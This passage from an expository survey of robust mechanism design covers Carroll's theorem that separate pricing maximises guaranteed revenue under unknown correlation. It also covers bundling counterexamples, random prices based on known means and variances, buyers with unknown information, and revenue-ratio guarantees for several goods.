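Each upward rate is the one-good flow into a value divided by the probability of that value. How one good's value moves does not depend on the other's current value, so the share of time each good spends at each value matches its marginal distribution. Only the joint resets link the two goods' values, making them positively correlated, though less strongly than under the comonotone distribution.

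The share of time spent at each type is its probability under F\*. For example, resets bring the point to (1, 2) at rate 1, and it leaves at a total rate of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so (1, 2) has probability 1/4. Solving the other equations in the same way gives the third column:

| Values | Comonotone probability | Probability under F\* | Buys from the four-option menu | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1/3 | 1/4 | Good 1 | 1 |
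| (1, 3) | 1/6 | 1/10 | Good 2 | 3 |
| (1, 4) | 0 | 3/20 | Good 2 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 1/12 | Good 1 | 1 |
| (2, 3) | 0 | 1/15 | Good 1 | 1 |
| (2, 4) | 1/2 | 7/20 | Both | 5 |

The four-option menu earns only 2.9 under F\*, compared with 3 from separate prices. The menu uses good 2 to divert buyers with a low value for good 1, but it also misses sales to buyers, such as type (2, 3), who would have paid 2 or more for each good. Under F\*, good 1 has a virtual value of 0 for every type that values it at 1, including (1, 3), so the seller no longer gains by treating these types differently.

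If a good's distribution needs ironing, its one-good flow contains loops, and the point sometimes moves down a step instead of up. Carroll (2017) checks in *Supplement to “Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening”* that the generalised virtual values from such a flow match Myerson's ironed ones. If no good needs ironing and the values are continuous, the point climbs steadily in every good between resets. All the goods then stay at the same percentile, so the joint distribution is again the comonotone one.

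For general continuous marginals, Carroll rounds the values to a fine grid and applies the finite result. A lemma by Madarász and Prat shows that rounding reduces the seller's revenue only slightly, because refunding a small fraction of every price keeps buyers from switching to much cheaper options. The theorem also covers product lines with several qualities, where the seller offers a separate menu for each line.

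### Why bundles guarantee less

Under the comonotone distribution with identical regular marginals, a bundle does as well as separate prices. For two goods with uniform values on [0, 1], a bundle at 1 and separate prices of 0.5 both earn 0.5. Deb shows with another joint distribution that the bundle does not guarantee this amount. The buyer's values fall with equal probability in one of three squares:

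- both values between 2/3 and 1;
- good 1 below 1/3 and good 2 between 1/3 and 2/3;
- good 2 below 1/3 and good 1 between 1/3 and 2/3.

Values are uniform within each square, so each good's value is still uniform on [0, 1]. But in the last two squares the total never exceeds 1, so a bundle priced at 1 sells only in the first square and earns 1/3. The best bundle price, about 0.574, earns about 0.474. A random bundle price earns an average of what fixed prices earn, so it can't reach 0.5 either.

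A fixed bundle price does worse still if the correlation is the worst one for that price. At a price p of at most 1, the bundle always sells to a buyer who values good 1 alone at p or more, so it sells with probability at least 1 − p. It may sell no more often than that, because whenever good 1 is worth less than p, good 2 may be worth slightly less than the difference. The guarantee is therefore p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Selling only good 1, at a price of 0.5, guarantees the same amount.

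Gravin and Lu, in *Correlation-Robust Mechanism Design*, give a general version of this calculation. For any menu with payments s(x), finding the worst joint distribution is a linear programme. Its dual looks for functions λ₁, …, λ_k, one per good, that satisfy

λ₁(x₁) + … + λ_k(x_k) ≤ s(x) for all x,

and maximises the expected value of the left-hand side. The maximum is the menu's guaranteed revenue. Separate prices lose nothing in this step because their payments are already a sum over goods. For the bundle at p, one can take λ₁ = p when x₁ is at least p, and zero otherwise, with λ₂ = 0. This gives p(1 − p) again. Gravin and Lu use the dual to prove Carroll's theorem without constructing a worst-case distribution.

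### The cost measured against Rev(F)

The theorem gives the revenue the seller can guarantee, but not how much she gives up if the correlation is favourable. The next table compares separate prices for two uniform goods with the bundle menu and the unrestricted menu that would be best if the goods were independent.

| How the values move | Each good at 0.5 | Pair only, at 0.816 | Each good at 0.667, pair at 0.862 | Rev(F) |
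|---|---|---|---|---|
| In opposite directions | 0.500 | 0.816 | 0.786 | 1 |
| Independently | 0.500 | 0.544 | 0.549 | 0.549 |
| Together | 0.500 | 0.483 | 0.490 | 0.500 |
| Deb's three squares | 0.500 | 0.355 | 0.337 | At least 0.569 |

Separate prices earn about 91 per cent of Rev(F) if the goods are independent, but only half if their values move in opposite directions. With uniform marginals, the share can never fall below half, because the full surplus is 1. For any marginals, a seller can find a lower bound on the share by dividing SRev(F) by the full surplus.

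Bundling does poorly in the last row, but another menu does better. Offering either good for 0.417 and the pair for 1.083 earns 0.569, provided the seller can stop buyers from buying the two goods separately.

For two goods, pricing each separately seems to sacrifice little revenue. The best menu for independent goods earns 0.049 more than separate prices if the goods are independent, but 0.163 less in the three-squares case. If these were the only two possibilities, a seller would prefer that menu only if she thought independence more than three times as likely as the three-squares case. The three-squares distribution is contrived, so many sellers might believe that and choose the menu.

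With many goods, a seller who guards against every possible correlation gives up much more revenue. For the 100 independent uniform goods of the previous section, separate prices earn only between 52 and 58 per cent of Rev(F). A seller with good reason to expect roughly independent values should hesitate before giving up so much for this protection.

### Is it plausible to know the marginals but nothing else?

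*Robustly Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods* (2021) calls it a "stark assumption" that the seller knows each good's marginal distribution exactly but nothing about the correlation. One defense is that marginals are much easier to estimate from data than the joint distribution. With ten goods and five possible values for each, the marginals contain 40 free probabilities and the joint distribution nearly ten million. Gravin and Lu note that the effort of learning a joint distribution grows exponentially with the number of goods, and that even testing for independence is difficult. Carroll imagines a shopkeeper with a thousand products who can estimate demand for each one but finds the joint distribution unmanageable.

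This justifies assuming that the seller doesn't know the full joint distribution, but not that the seller knows nothing about the correlation. A shop that keeps its receipts can see which products customers buy together, and a few such facts may rule out the worst case. The assumption that the seller knows nothing about the correlation fits better when the seller has sold the goods to different groups of customers, or is about to combine product lines previously sold in separate shops.

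Carroll shows that the seller should still sell separately in some cases where she doesn't know the marginals exactly. Suppose she knows only that each F_i belongs to some set, and each set contains a single worst distribution for a seller of that good alone. If she also considers every correlation possible, she should sell each good using the mechanism with the best revenue guarantee for that good. The result can change if she has another kind of information about the marginals, such as their averages.

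Carroll prefers to treat the theorem as a baseline for theory rather than a description of how sellers behave. It shows that the case for bundling always depends on some knowledge of how values move together, even though earlier work had found that some form of bundling is profitable for almost every continuous distribution.

### How easily extra information overturns the result

Some extra information, such as knowing that a particular bundling menu earns more than separate prices, overturns the result trivially. Whether more natural information helps depends on the marginals. For example, suppose two goods are each worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller learns that the correlation between their values is not positive. Both values are then 1 at most a quarter of the time, so a bundle priced at 3 sells at least three quarters of the time. This raises her guaranteed expected revenue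 from 2 to 2.25.

Now suppose that each good is worth 2 with probability only 0.2. Pricing each good at 1 earns 2 in total. Letting all the probability flow straight to type (1, 1) shows that Rev(F) is also 2 under every joint distribution, so knowing the correlation would not increase this seller's revenue. *Optimality of Separate Selling with Finite-Support Values* (2026) characterises when separate selling is exactly optimal for sellers who know that their goods are independent, and derives conditions on the marginals that show how restrictive this is.

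Carroll tested how common the two outcomes are by drawing 1,000 random pairs of marginals on the values 1 to 5. In 975 cases, knowing that the correlation was not positive did not raise the seller's best guarantee above SRev(F). Carroll concedes that this is a weak test, because a single inequality still allows a wide range of joint distributions.

A stronger restriction, negative affiliation, requires the correlation to be non-positive even among buyers whose values lie within any given ranges. With two goods, continuous marginals and best prices inside the range of values, this is enough to make bundling worthwhile. The two uniform goods show why. If the seller keeps each good at 0.5 but offers the pair for 0.9 instead of 1, independence has three effects:

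- The 25 per cent of buyers who would have bought both goods anyway pay 0.1 less, which costs 0.025.
- Another 10 per cent would have bought one good and now add the other for 0.4, which brings in 0.040.
- A further 0.5 per cent would have bought nothing and now pay 0.9, which brings in 0.0045.

Revenue rises from 0.5 to about 0.52. Under the comonotone distribution, however, the second group is empty and the discount lowers revenue to 0.495. Under negative affiliation, the ratio of the second group to the first is at least as high as under independence, so a small enough discount never lowers revenue. Carroll proves that choosing at random between a small and a large discount guarantees strictly more than SRev(F).

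The theorem does not depend on a single peculiar worst case when each good has finitely many possible values and a unique best price. In that case, Carroll constructs a joint distribution for which separate prices are the only optimal mechanism. Because the seller's linear programme has finitely many corner solutions, separate prices remain optimal for every joint distribution close enough to this one. With continuous values, a slight change in the joint distribution usually makes a small bundle discount or surcharge profitable, but the gain is also small.

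The same construction settles uniqueness in the finite case. Deb notes that the theorem does not establish that separate prices are the only mechanism with the best guarantee. But if they are the only optimum for some distribution in the ambiguity set, every other mechanism earns less under that distribution and so guarantees less. Ties can arise when a good has several best prices. For example, if two goods are each worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, the seller guarantees 2 by charging 1 for each, charging 2 for each, or selling them only as a pair for 2. Deb mentions that the seller can choose between tied mechanisms by using a best guess about F, or by discarding any mechanism if another does at least as well under every distribution and better under some.

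### Budgets and buyers who want only one good

Gravin and Lu prove that if the buyer has a limited budget B that the seller knows, the seller should still sell the goods separately, but first divide B into fixed amounts B₁, …, B_k. She then sells each good i as if the buyer had only B_i to spend on it, and chooses the division that maximises the sum of the single-good revenues.

Suppose the buyer has a budget of 0.6 and her values for two goods are each uniform on [0, 1]. The seller splits the budget equally, charges 0.3 for each good, and earns 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 under every correlation. If the seller instead charged 0.5 for each good, the optimal price without a budget, the buyer could afford only one, and revenue would be 0.25 when the two values are always equal.

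Selling to a buyer who wants only one good is harder, because the goods compete with each other. *Escaping Cannibalization?* (Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one good priced at $1 and another at $1,000,000. A buyer who values them at $1.50 and $1,000,000.25 takes the cheaper one, because it leaves a surplus of 50 cents instead of 25. The revenue from a list of prices therefore depends on the correlation, and the worst correlation for a given list is one that makes such switches as frequent as possible.

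An efficient algorithm can find this worst correlation for given prices, but finding good prices is harder. Babaioff and colleagues prove that, for n goods and any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to get within a factor of n^(1/2 − ε) of the best guarantee from any price list. For 100 goods, that factor is close to 10 when ε is small. They also give examples where the best price list guarantees more than any list whose revenue is the same under every correlation, and the gap grows without limit as goods are added. A mechanism can therefore earn the same revenue under every correlation without being robustly optimal.

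The problem becomes easier if every marginal has a monotone hazard rate, a condition stricter than regularity that rules out long tails. The seller can then offer only the good with the highest median value, at a price equal to that median. This secures at least 1/3.5 of the best guarantee any mechanism could achieve. For two uniform goods, it means selling one of them for 0.5 and earning 0.25 in expectation. No mechanism guarantees more, because the buyer may value both goods equally, in which case the second adds nothing. This result leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can secure any constant share when the marginals are merely regular.

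*Correlation-Robust Optimal Auctions* (2021) studies the sale of one good to several bidders when the seller knows the distribution of each bidder's value but not how the values are correlated. Under certain regularity conditions, a suitably randomized mechanism again earns the same revenue under every correlation. It also has the best revenue guarantee among mechanisms in which honesty is optimal whatever the other bidders do.

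Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, look for the common reason behind such results. In their main model, a designer can assign probabilities to only some parts of a person's private information, and they ask when she should ignore the rest. Their main condition is that people who differ only in those remaining parts are all most tempted by the same lie, so treating them differently would not relax the truthfulness constraints. An extension covers unknown correlation and generalises Carroll's theorem. They also show that separation can fail if the designer cannot use payments.

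## Guaranteed revenue from averages, spreads and unknown buyer information

Few sellers know a marginal distribution exactly. A seller may learn from a survey or a short sales history what buyers would pay on average, and perhaps how much their values vary, but little more. She can still guarantee some revenue, and the best way to do so depends on which averages and spreads she knows.

### One good with a known average

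Suppose a good is worth between 0 and 1 to each buyer, with an average value of m. If the seller posts a fixed price p below m, revenue is lowest when some buyers value the good at 1 and the rest value it just below p. For the average to be m, the share of buyers who value it at 1 must be (m − p)/(1 − p), so the seller is guaranteed revenue of p(m − p)/(1 − p) per buyer. The best fixed price is 1 − √(1 − m), which guarantees (1 − √(1 − m))². For m = 1/2, the seller charges 0.293 and is guaranteed 0.086.

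A random price does better because Nature can't place buyers just below it. Let r be the number between 0 and 1 that solves

r(1 − ln r) = m,

and let the seller draw a price p between r and 1 with density 1/(p·ln(1/r)). A buyer with value v ≥ r then pays (v − r)/ln(1/r) on average. A buyer with a value below r pays nothing, which is more than the negative number this formula would give. Under any distribution with average m, revenue is therefore at least (m − r)/ln(1/r), which equals r.

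No mechanism guarantees more than r, because the buyer's value may follow an equal-revenue distribution, where it is at least p with probability r/p for every p from r to 1. The best revenue is then r, and the average value is r + ∫ᵣ¹ (r/p) dp = r(1 − ln r) = m, as required.

| Average value | Best fixed price | Its guarantee | Guarantee of the random price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.018 | 0.068 |
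| 0.50 | 0.293 | 0.086 | 0.187 |
| 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.382 |
| 0.90 | 0.684 | 0.468 | 0.588 |

If the value is in fact uniform on [0, 1], the random price earns about 0.197, compared with the benchmark of 0.25. The seller therefore gives up about a fifth of the benchmark revenue to protect herself against every other distribution.

### Adding the spread

The random price works because the payment is a straight line in v wherever it is positive, so its average depends only on the average of v. A seller who also knows the average of v² can use a curved payment rule. *Optimal selling mechanisms under moment conditions* (Carrasco, Luz and colleagues, 2018) solves the problem for a seller who knows the first N moments, meaning the averages of v, v² and so on up to vᴺ. The best payment rule follows a polynomial of degree N, except that it never goes below zero and never falls as the value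 rises, so the seller has only N numbers left to choose. *Selling to the Mean* (Kos and Messner, 2015) had studied a seller who knows only that the average lies in some interval.

Che and Zhong, in *Robustly Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods*, give a price formula for a wide range of measures of spread. If the seller knows the average m of v and the average s of v², the lowest price α and the highest price β solve

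α(1 + ln(β/α)) = m and 2αβ − α² = s.

The seller draws a price p between α and β with density proportional to (β − p)/p, which guarantees her an expected revenue of α. The factor β − p makes high prices less likely than they would be under a density proportional to 1/p.

If the buyer's value has an average of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 0.289, the same as for a uniform value, the seller guarantees revenue of 0.190. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the guarantee rises to 0.303, which is still only 61 per cent of the average value.

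In the uniform case, learning the variance raises the guarantee only from 0.187 to 0.190. Knowing both the variance and the upper limit of 1 doesn't raise it further, because β is about 0.97 and the worst distribution already satisfies the limit. More generally, an extra fact leaves the guarantee unchanged if the worst distribution is consistent with it.

### Several goods in groups

Che and Zhong study a seller who divides several goods into groups. She knows the average value of each good and the spread of each group's *total* value, measured by the average of some convex function φ of that total. If φ is the square, this amounts to knowing the variance. She does not know how the groups' totals are correlated, or how each total is divided among the group's goods. Che and Zhong prove that she should sell each group as a bundle at its own random price, drawn independently of the others.

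Under the theorem, the seller should sell the goods separately if every group contains one good, and as a single bundle if one group contains them all. For groupings between these extremes, such as a publisher who knows the spread of readers' total values for her newspapers and the spread for her magazines, the seller should offer one bundle per group, here one newspaper bundle and one magazine bundle.

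The proof uses a worst-case distribution in which a single random number X determines every value. X is at least x with probability 1/x, for x ≥ 1. The total value of group K is α_K·X, capped at β_K, and each good makes up a fixed share of its group's total. All values rise together, so the previous section's comonotone argument applies. Every good has a virtual value of zero until its group reaches the cap, where the virtual value equals the full value. Group K reaches its cap with probability α_K/β_K and is then worth β_K, so it contributes at most α_K to revenue. No menu can therefore earn more than the sum of the α_K.

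The random bundle prices guarantee that sum for the same reason as with one good. When a group's total value is between the lowest and highest prices, the average payment for the group is a combination of that value and φ of that value, and the seller knows the averages of both.

### Distributions that defeat the wrong grouping

Under this worst distribution, a single price for the bundle of all goods, separate prices and group bundles can all earn the same revenue, so this distribution does not explain why the seller should prefer one format. Che and Zhong find the reason in the other distributions that the seller considers possible. The theorem also holds in simple cases where she knows an upper limit on each group's total instead of its spread, and the price density is again proportional to 1/p.

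Suppose two goods are each worth at most 1, with averages of 0.7 and 0.3. Separate random prices guarantee revenue of 0.334 + 0.087 = 0.421. A bundle guarantees at most 0.373, because the values may be distributed so that their total is at least t with probability 0.373/t, for every t from 0.373 to 2. A high bundle price turns away buyers who value one good at 1 but care little about the other, and separate prices avoid this loss. If both goods average 0.5, separate prices and a bundle both guarantee 0.373. In general, the theorem rules out combining groups only if their ratios β_K/α_K differ.

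Suppose the seller knows that each good is worth 0.5 on average and that the pair is worth at most 2, but knows no separate limit for either good. A random bundle price guarantees 0.373. In the worst distribution above, both goods are worth 1 with probability 0.187. A distribution in which 91 per cent of these buyers instead value one good at 2 and the other at nothing, with half favouring each good, is also consistent with what the seller knows. Each buyer's value for the pair is unchanged, so the bundle still earns 0.373, but the best separate prices earn only 0.341.

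Here the seller bundles because values within the group could be negatively correlated, which is when economists usually recommend bundling. In the worst distribution, however, the values are perfectly positively correlated.

### When the seller knows the distribution of the total

The argument for bundling does not depend on averages and variances. Suppose a subscription service knows the distribution of its customers' total value for the catalogue, because it has tried many subscription prices, but doesn't know how customers divide that value among the titles. The best bundle price earns BRev(F) however they divide it.

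No menu guarantees more, because each good i might make up the same share a_i of every buyer's total value T. An option that includes good i with probability q_i is then worth T·Σ a_i·q_i, the same as a chance Σ a_i·q_i of getting a single good worth T. Myerson's theory for one good therefore applies, and the best bundle price is optimal.

Che and Zhong extend this result to any number of groups, using Carroll's theorem to handle the unknown correlation between them. The seller may also be unsure of the distribution of each group's total. Under mild technical conditions, she should still sell by group if her ambiguity set contains every joint distribution that produces the same group totals.

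### Buyers who have not yet learned their values

So far, buyers have known exactly what the goods are worth to them. Someone who subscribes to a film service before watching any of its films can only estimate their value. In *Multi-Dimensional Screening*, Deb and Roesler (2021) study a seller who knows the distribution of the true values but not what the buyer has learned about them. Her ambiguity set contains every distribution of estimates that some source of information, or signal, could produce.

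Deb and Roesler assume that relabelling the goods would leave the joint distribution of their values unchanged. This holds for goods with independent, identically distributed values and for many goods with correlated values. Under this assumption, selling all the goods as one bundle at a random price guarantees the most revenue. The theorem also covers some complements and substitutes, but the proof is easiest to follow for additive values.

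1. *What the buyer can believe about the bundle.* Let T be the true total value and S the buyer's estimate of it. S has the same average as T but is less spread out, because each estimate averages over several possible totals. Conversely, some signal produces every distribution of S that is less spread out in this sense.
2. *Make the estimates move together.* Let the buyer learn only about the total. Since the goods are interchangeable, the buyer's estimate for each of the n goods is S/n. A comonotone signal can therefore produce any possible distribution of bundle estimates.
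3. *Reduce the problem to one good.* Under such a signal, each good makes up a fixed share of the total estimate, so no menu earns more than the best bundle price. Nature now only has to find the distribution of S for which the best price earns least.
4. *Solve the one-good problem.* Du did this in 2018. The worst S has an equal-revenue distribution that starts at the lowest possible point π while remaining no more spread out than T. The seller draws her price between π and a higher point s\*, with density proportional to 1/p.

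The point s\* is where the limit on the spread of S binds. To check the guarantee, note that a buyer with an estimate S above π pays on average

(min{S, s\*} − π)/ln(s\*/π).

This formula rises in a straight line and then levels off, so spreading out the estimates can lower its average but never raise it. The average is lowest, at π, when the buyer knows T exactly. Buyers with estimates below π pay nothing, which is more than the negative amount the formula gives for them, so the seller's average revenue is always at least π.

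For two independent goods with uniform values on [0, 1], π is about 0.482 and s\* about 1.035. If buyers know their values exactly, the random price earns 0.506, or 93 per cent of what the best bundle price would earn. That best price, 0.816, does badly if buyers learn only whether their two values add up to more than about 1.28. Buyers whose values add up to less estimate the pair at just under 0.816 and refuse it, so the seller makes a sale only 26 per cent of the time and earns 0.214.

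Selling the goods separately also guarantees less revenue than the random bundle price. With one good whose value is uniformly distributed, the seller can guarantee 0.204 when the buyer's information is unknown. Nature can choose an independent signal for each good, so separate prices for two such goods guarantee only 0.407 in total. The bundle's guarantee per good is 0.204 for one good and 0.241 for two. Deb and Roesler prove that for independent goods with the same distribution, the guarantee per good never falls as the number of goods grows, and approaches the average value of a good.

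The signal that hurts the seller most is also the best one for buyers. If the seller knew buyers had this signal, she would charge 0.482 for the pair, and everyone would buy. Buyers' average surplus would be 0.518, compared with 0.274 if they knew their values exactly and faced the price of 0.816. They gain from learning less because the seller responds with a lower price.

Deb and Roesler suggest that the theorem may help explain why Netflix and Spotify sell bundles. It explains their pricing less well, because the theorem calls for a random bundle price and these services post fixed prices. For the two uniform goods, the best fixed bundle price guarantees revenue of only 0.363, compared with 0.482 for the random price.

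### Goods that are not interchangeable

The assumption of interchangeable goods is restrictive. Deb and Roesler note that their proof fails if, for example, one pair of goods is positively correlated and another negatively, even when every good has the same marginal distribution. A buyer who learned only about the total value might then value the goods differently, and a comonotone signal might no longer produce every distribution of bundle estimates.

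Che and Zhong replace it with a weaker condition. Each good's average share of a buyer's total value must be the same whatever that total is. One good can still be worth twice as much as another on average and have a different variance. They also divide the goods into groups again. The seller knows the joint distribution of true values within each group, but not the correlation between groups or what the buyer has learned. She should again sell each group as a bundle at a random price.

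For example, an investment bank that understands how assets move within each industry but not how industries move together should offer one index fund per industry. If every group contains a single good, the condition always holds and the seller should price each good separately. This result extends Carroll's theorem to buyers whose information is unknown.

### Many independent goods with long tails

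Under the grouping theorem, the seller should sell goods separately when she knows the mean and variance of each good's value but not how the values are correlated. If she also knows that the values are independent, she can guarantee more by bundling. Take 100 goods, each with an average value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289. If she knows only the means and variances, she can guarantee 0.19 per good. If she also knows the values are independent, then she knows their total has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of only 2.9. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, a bundle priced at 41.5 then earns at least 37.2, or 0.37 per good. As the number of goods grows, the guarantee per good approaches the full average value.

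This argument requires a finite variance. Demand for books, films and spare parts often has such long tails that the variance may be infinite. In *Robust Optimality of Bundling Goods Beyond Finite Variance*, first posted in October 2025, van Eck, Kleer and van Leeuwaarden instead assume that the seller knows each good's mean μ and mean absolute deviation d. They prove that, as the number of independent goods grows, no mechanism can guarantee more than μ − d/2 per good. A bundle at a fixed price achieves this, so the seller doesn't need to randomize the price.

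Suppose there are 1,000 goods with μ = 1 and d = 0.5. Each good is worth about 0.75, except for a one-in-a-million chance of being worth about 250,000. These rare values make up a quarter of the average, which is the missing d/2. About 99.9 per cent of buyers have none of these rare values and would pay about 750 for the bundle. The seller could instead charge about 250,750 and sell only to the remaining 0.1 per cent, but this would earn only about 251 averaged over all buyers.

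The seller can't combine the two policies. To charge a buyer 250,000 for one good, she must leave that good out of the option that ordinary buyers choose, and any of the 1,000 goods could be the valuable one. If ordinary buyers receive each good with an average chance of q, her revenue per good is at most about 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. When d exceeds μ, the rare values supply more than half of the average, but Nature limits the revenue from selling only to buyers with those values by spreading the values over several very different scales. The seller can profit from only one of these scales.

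To prove that the bundle achieves μ − d/2, van Eck and colleagues ignore values above a high cutoff. Those values contribute at most slightly more than d/2 to each good's average. The remaining values are bounded, so Chebyshev's inequality applies to their total.

The result describes a limit as the number of goods grows, and the seller may never come close to it. With μ = 1 and d = 0.5, the price formula in the proof gives a revenue bound that is positive only for more than about 50 billion goods. A lower price gives a useful bound with fewer goods. With 100,000 goods, the same inequality shows that a price of 0.44 per good guarantees revenue of 0.43 per good, still far below the limiting 0.75. The paper leaves the true speed of convergence open.

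### How the seller's knowledge determines the format

Deb points out that different models of what the seller doesn't know can lead to entirely different mechanisms. The table below shows this by keeping the truth fixed and varying what the seller knows about it. In every row, the values of the two goods are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. Buyers know their own values, and the seller knows that they do unless otherwise noted.

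| What the seller knows | Best format | Guaranteed revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The joint distribution | Single goods and a discounted pair | 0.549 |
| The distribution of the total | Bundle, fixed price | 0.544 |
| Each marginal | Separate, fixed prices | 0.500 |
| The joint distribution, but not what buyers have learned | Bundle, random price | 0.482 |
| Each good's mean and the variance of the total | Bundle, random price | 0.454 |
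| Each marginal, but not what buyers have learned | Separate, random prices | 0.407 |
| Each good's mean and variance | Separate, random prices | 0.380 |
| Each good's mean and upper limit | Either, random prices | 0.373 |

Selling separately is better when the seller knows facts about the individual goods, while bundling is better when the seller knows facts about their total value. The variance of the total is more useful to this seller than the variances of the two goods, because it shows that high values for one good partly offset low values for the other. The separate variances don't rule out that the two values are always high or low together.

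Actual pricing sometimes fits this pattern, but causation could run either way. A supermarket records sales product by product and mostly prices products individually, while a streaming service sees how many people subscribe at each price and sells only the bundle. Their data may have led them to these formats, but each firm also collects the data that its existing format generates. A shop that has never offered a bundle can't observe the demand for one, so separate prices remain its safest choice.

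Sellers often have some information of both kinds. If the seller in the table knows the marginals and the distribution of the total, she can guarantee revenue of at least 0.544. A menu that offers single goods alongside a discounted bundle might guarantee more. Many shops use such menus, but Che and Zhong wrote in 2022 that they did not know what kind of ambiguity would make one robustly optimal.

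## Ratio and regret guarantees for several goods

The previous section's guarantees are amounts of money, but a seller may also want to know how they compare with Rev(F), the most she could have earned had she known F. If she knows every good's mean, she also knows the full surplus, which is the sum of the means. Rev(F) never exceeds the full surplus, so dividing her guaranteed revenue by the full surplus gives a share of Rev(F) that she is sure to reach. Most guarantees for several goods use the full surplus in place of Rev(F) in this way, since nobody can compute Rev(F) for every F in the ambiguity set. A mechanism that earns 30 per cent of the full surplus earns at least 30 per cent of Rev(F), but the converse need not hold, because Rev(F) may be far below the full surplus.

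### One good with a known mean and standard deviation

In *Robust Revenue Maximization Under Minimal Statistical Information*, Giannakopoulos, Poças and Tsigonias-Dimitriadis (2019) study a seller who knows only the mean μ of each good's value and an upper bound σ on its standard deviation. They compare her revenue with that of a seller who knows the distribution F and uses the best mechanism for it. For one good, they use the random price that Carrasco and colleagues designed to maximise guaranteed revenue, and call it the log-lottery. As in the previous section, the price lies between α and β, with density proportional to (β − p)/p, and guarantees revenue of α.

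If the buyer's value has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of at most 10, the price lies between 2.78 and 37.4, and the seller's expected revenue is at least 2.78. This is 27.8 per cent of the full surplus, and so at least 27.8 per cent of Rev(F). An upper bound on the standard deviation is enough because the average payment is a concave quadratic in the buyer's value between α and β, so less variation in the value raises the average payment.

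The two ends of the price range satisfy α(1 + ln(β/α)) = μ, so the guaranteed share is

α/μ = 1/(1 + ln(β/α)).

This is the formula for a good worth between 1 and h, with β/α in place of h. The seller uses the mean and deviation instead of a known range. The ratio β/α grows only slightly faster than the square of σ/μ, so the inverse of the guaranteed share grows with the logarithm of σ/μ.

A fixed price does much worse when values vary widely. The best fixed price here is 5.47. In its worst case, 83 per cent of buyers value the good at just under 5.47 and the rest value it at about 32.1. The seller sells only to the second group and earns 0.93. A seller who knew F could earn about 5.47 by charging either just under 5.47 or 32.1, so the fixed price guarantees 17 per cent of Rev(F). In general, the best fixed price guarantees a share of Rev(F) whose inverse lies between 1 + 4(σ/μ)² and 2 +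 4(σ/μ)².

| Deviation divided by mean | Log-lottery, share of full surplus | Best fixed price, share of Rev(F) | Limit for any mechanism, share of Rev(F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 37% | 82% |
| 1 | 28% | 17% | 59% |
| 2 | 19% | 5.6% | 38% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.25% | 18% |

The last column comes from a family of distributions under which an informed seller collects the full surplus. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of at most 10, the good can be worth 10 for certain, 20 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, or anything in between, such as 12.50 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. An informed seller earns 10 in every case. But Nature can randomize among these distributions so that every price from 10 to 20 earns 5.91 on average. No mechanism averages more than that, so every mechanism earns at most 59 per cent of Rev(F) under at least one of the distributions. In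 general, the upper limit on this guaranteed share is 1/(1 + ln(1 + σ²/μ²)).

The distributions under which a fixed price performs worst would not prove this limit. They have two possible values and a standard deviation of exactly σ. Giannakopoulos and colleagues show that choosing between two prices by coin toss, here 5 and 20, earns at least a quarter of Rev(F) under all of them, however large σ is.

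### What the full surplus costs as a stand-in

When the mean and standard deviation are both 10, the largest share of the full surplus that any mechanism can guarantee is 27.8 per cent. The largest share of Rev(F) that can be guaranteed is between 27.8 and 59 per cent. The log-lottery's guarantee and the upper limit fall at the same rate as σ/μ grows, but they are far apart for moderate deviations.

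A seller who faces an ordinary distribution does better than either comparison suggests. If the value is exponential with mean and standard deviation 10, the log-lottery earns about 3.02. This is 30 per cent of the full surplus but 82 per cent of Rev(F), which is the 3.68 earned by the best price.

When values vary little, the guaranteed percentage can be higher against Rev(F) than against the full surplus, because Rev(F) can be smaller. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, no mechanism can guarantee more than 73 per cent of the full surplus, but a fixed price of 8.15 guarantees 77 per cent of Rev(F).

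The choice of comparator also explains a gap in earlier work. Azar and Micali had found the fixed price with the most guaranteed revenue and compared that revenue with the full surplus. For a mean and deviation of 10, their price is about 4.05 and the comparison certifies 10.6 per cent. Measured against Rev(F), the same price secures about 15 per cent, and 5.47 secures 17. For large deviations, their method puts the inverse share at about 6.75(σ/μ)², where the true figure for the best fixed price is about 4(σ/μ)². (If the distribution has a monotone hazard rate, they also show that simply charging the mean secures 1/e of Rev(F), or 37 per cent, with no information about the deviation.)

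### Several goods with known means and deviations

With several goods, the seller can run a separate log-lottery for each. The revenue guarantees and the means both add up, whatever the correlation, so her guaranteed share of the full surplus is the average of the single-good shares, weighted by the means. This average is at least the share for the good with the largest σ/μ, which is the bound Giannakopoulos and colleagues state, and it is often much higher. If two goods both have a mean of 10 and their standard deviations are 5 and 20, the seller secures 30 per cent of the surplus, compared with 19 per cent under that bound.

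This guarantee does not shrink as the number of goods grows, and it does not require the goods' values to be independent. Even setting a fixed, separate price for each good guarantees a positive share of Rev(F) here, although *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods* (2013) proves that no menu of limited size does so for correlated goods in general. The bound on σ/μ rules out the endless sequences of ever rarer and richer buyers described earlier.

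For fixed prices, however, the sharper single-good figure does not extend to several goods, because it compares the seller's revenue with that from the best price for one good, and Rev(F) for several goods can exceed the sum of the single-good optima. Giannakopoulos and colleagues therefore use the full surplus as the benchmark, with Azar and Micali's weaker bound. If every good has a mean and standard deviation of 10, that bound guarantees that fixed separate prices earn at least 10.6 per cent of the full surplus.

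If the goods' values are independent, the seller can apply the log-lottery to the whole bundle, whose value has a standard deviation of at most √(σ₁² + … + σ_k²). When each good's value has a mean and standard deviation of 10, this guarantees the seller 34 per cent of the full surplus for 2 goods, 51 per cent for 10, 73 per cent for 100 and 86 per cent for 1,000. Selling each good by a separate lottery guarantees 28 per cent, however many goods there are.

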